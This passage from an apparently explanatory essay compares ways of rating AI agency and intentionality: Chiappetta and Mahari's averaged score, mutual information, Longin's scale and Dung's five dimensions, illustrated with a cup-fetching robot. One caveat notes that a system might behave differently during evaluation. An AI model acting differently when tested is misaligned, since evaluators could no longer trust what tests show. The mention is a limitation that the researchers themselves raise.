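
score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

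Volition here means starting actions without a prompt, and temporal commitment means sticking to a plan despite interruptions. A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight. They estimate its score at about 3, which puts it at level 3, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the most important clauses.

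Because the ratings are weighted equally, a system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and also reach level 3. It would pursue its plans persistently with no regard for the consequences, so it may need different safeguards from the contract program. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate ratings as well as the average. They also stress that nobody has validated the test, that human raters may disagree, and that a system might behave differently during evaluation.

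They define intentionality as a profile of behaviour, and mean something close to acting with intentions. A high score would therefore be evidence of commitment and planning, but it would not show whether any state of the system was about a contract in its own right.

### Why no score measures aboutness

The measures of shared information, disabling parts, and Φ are relevant to unity. The comparison of agents with devices, the test for adaptation, and the scores for choices are relevant to directedness at goals. Mutual information might seem to measure aboutness too, since the robot's "cup here" state shares information with the presence of cups.

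But mutual information is symmetrical, so the cup shares as much information with the robot's state as the state does with the cup, yet nobody thinks the cup is about the robot. A state that came on only when a cup was absent would also share as much information with cups as one that came on only when a cup was present.

Mistakes are harder to account for with mutual information. If the state comes on for small bowls as well as cups, it shares more information with "cup or small bowl" than with "cup". If shared information determined the state's meaning, the robot's mistaken reach for a bowl would therefore count as correct. With a record of the robot's training, mutual information could help to apply Dretske's theory, but a defender of the theory would still have to explain why what the state indicated during training fixed its meaning.

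Measures of goals also don't show whether a system's states have meaning of their own, because the researcher supplies the meaning when she describes the goal. When she tests whether "heat the coldest room" predicts the heating controller's choices, the word "room" is part of her description. The controller can score the full 2 bits whether its states are about rooms in their own right or only because engineers read them that way.

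### Profiles instead of verdicts

If the measures disagree, it may be a mistake to look for one number or a yes-or-no answer. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that strict theories of agency exclude every existing AI system, while broad ones include them all. Enactivists use three conditions for minimal agency to exclude robots, but Longin thinks even ordinary AI systems meet them, because these systems are programmed to pursue goals and to distinguish themselves from their surroundings. Enactivists would answer that the programmers supplied both the goals and the distinction. Longin proposes a scale that includes intermediate kinds of agency, such as that of a system that remembers where it last encountered an object and acts on that information. Shakey did something like this when it drove to where a box had been.

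A scale still puts every system in a single order. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions instead, and a system can be high on one and low on another. One system has more agency overall only if it is at least equal on all five and higher on at least one. The cup robot's profile might look like this:

| Dimension | What raises it | The cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances, and at a higher level weighing the value of outcomes | At least minimal |
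| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning | Mixed, since it learned its movements but waits for requests |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Fairly high |
| Planning | Pursuing long-term goals through learned intermediate steps | Some, over a few minutes |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and being able to reflect on them | No sign of it |

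Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as the basic dimension of agency, and he thinks a system without it isn't an agent at all. He follows Dennett in holding that a system is goal-directed in this sense if its behavior can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but he denies that agency consists only in being predictable in this way.

An experiment used with animals could help place the robot higher or lower on that dimension. Psychologists train an animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal stops working for it straight away. Stopping suggests that the animal was weighing the outcome, while carrying on suggests habit. The owner could tell her robot that the blue cup is cracked and useless, then ask for something to drink from. If the robot still fetched the blue cup because training had rewarded that movement, it would be relying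 on habit.

Like Chiappetta and Mahari, Dung uses "intentionality" to mean something narrower than aboutness. For him it requires beliefs that can combine with one another and with different motives. The cup robot doesn't meet this requirement, because its touch readings can't combine with the owner's request. If an engineer sent those readings to the planner, the robot would come closer to having such beliefs, even if its position on the other four dimensions stayed the same.
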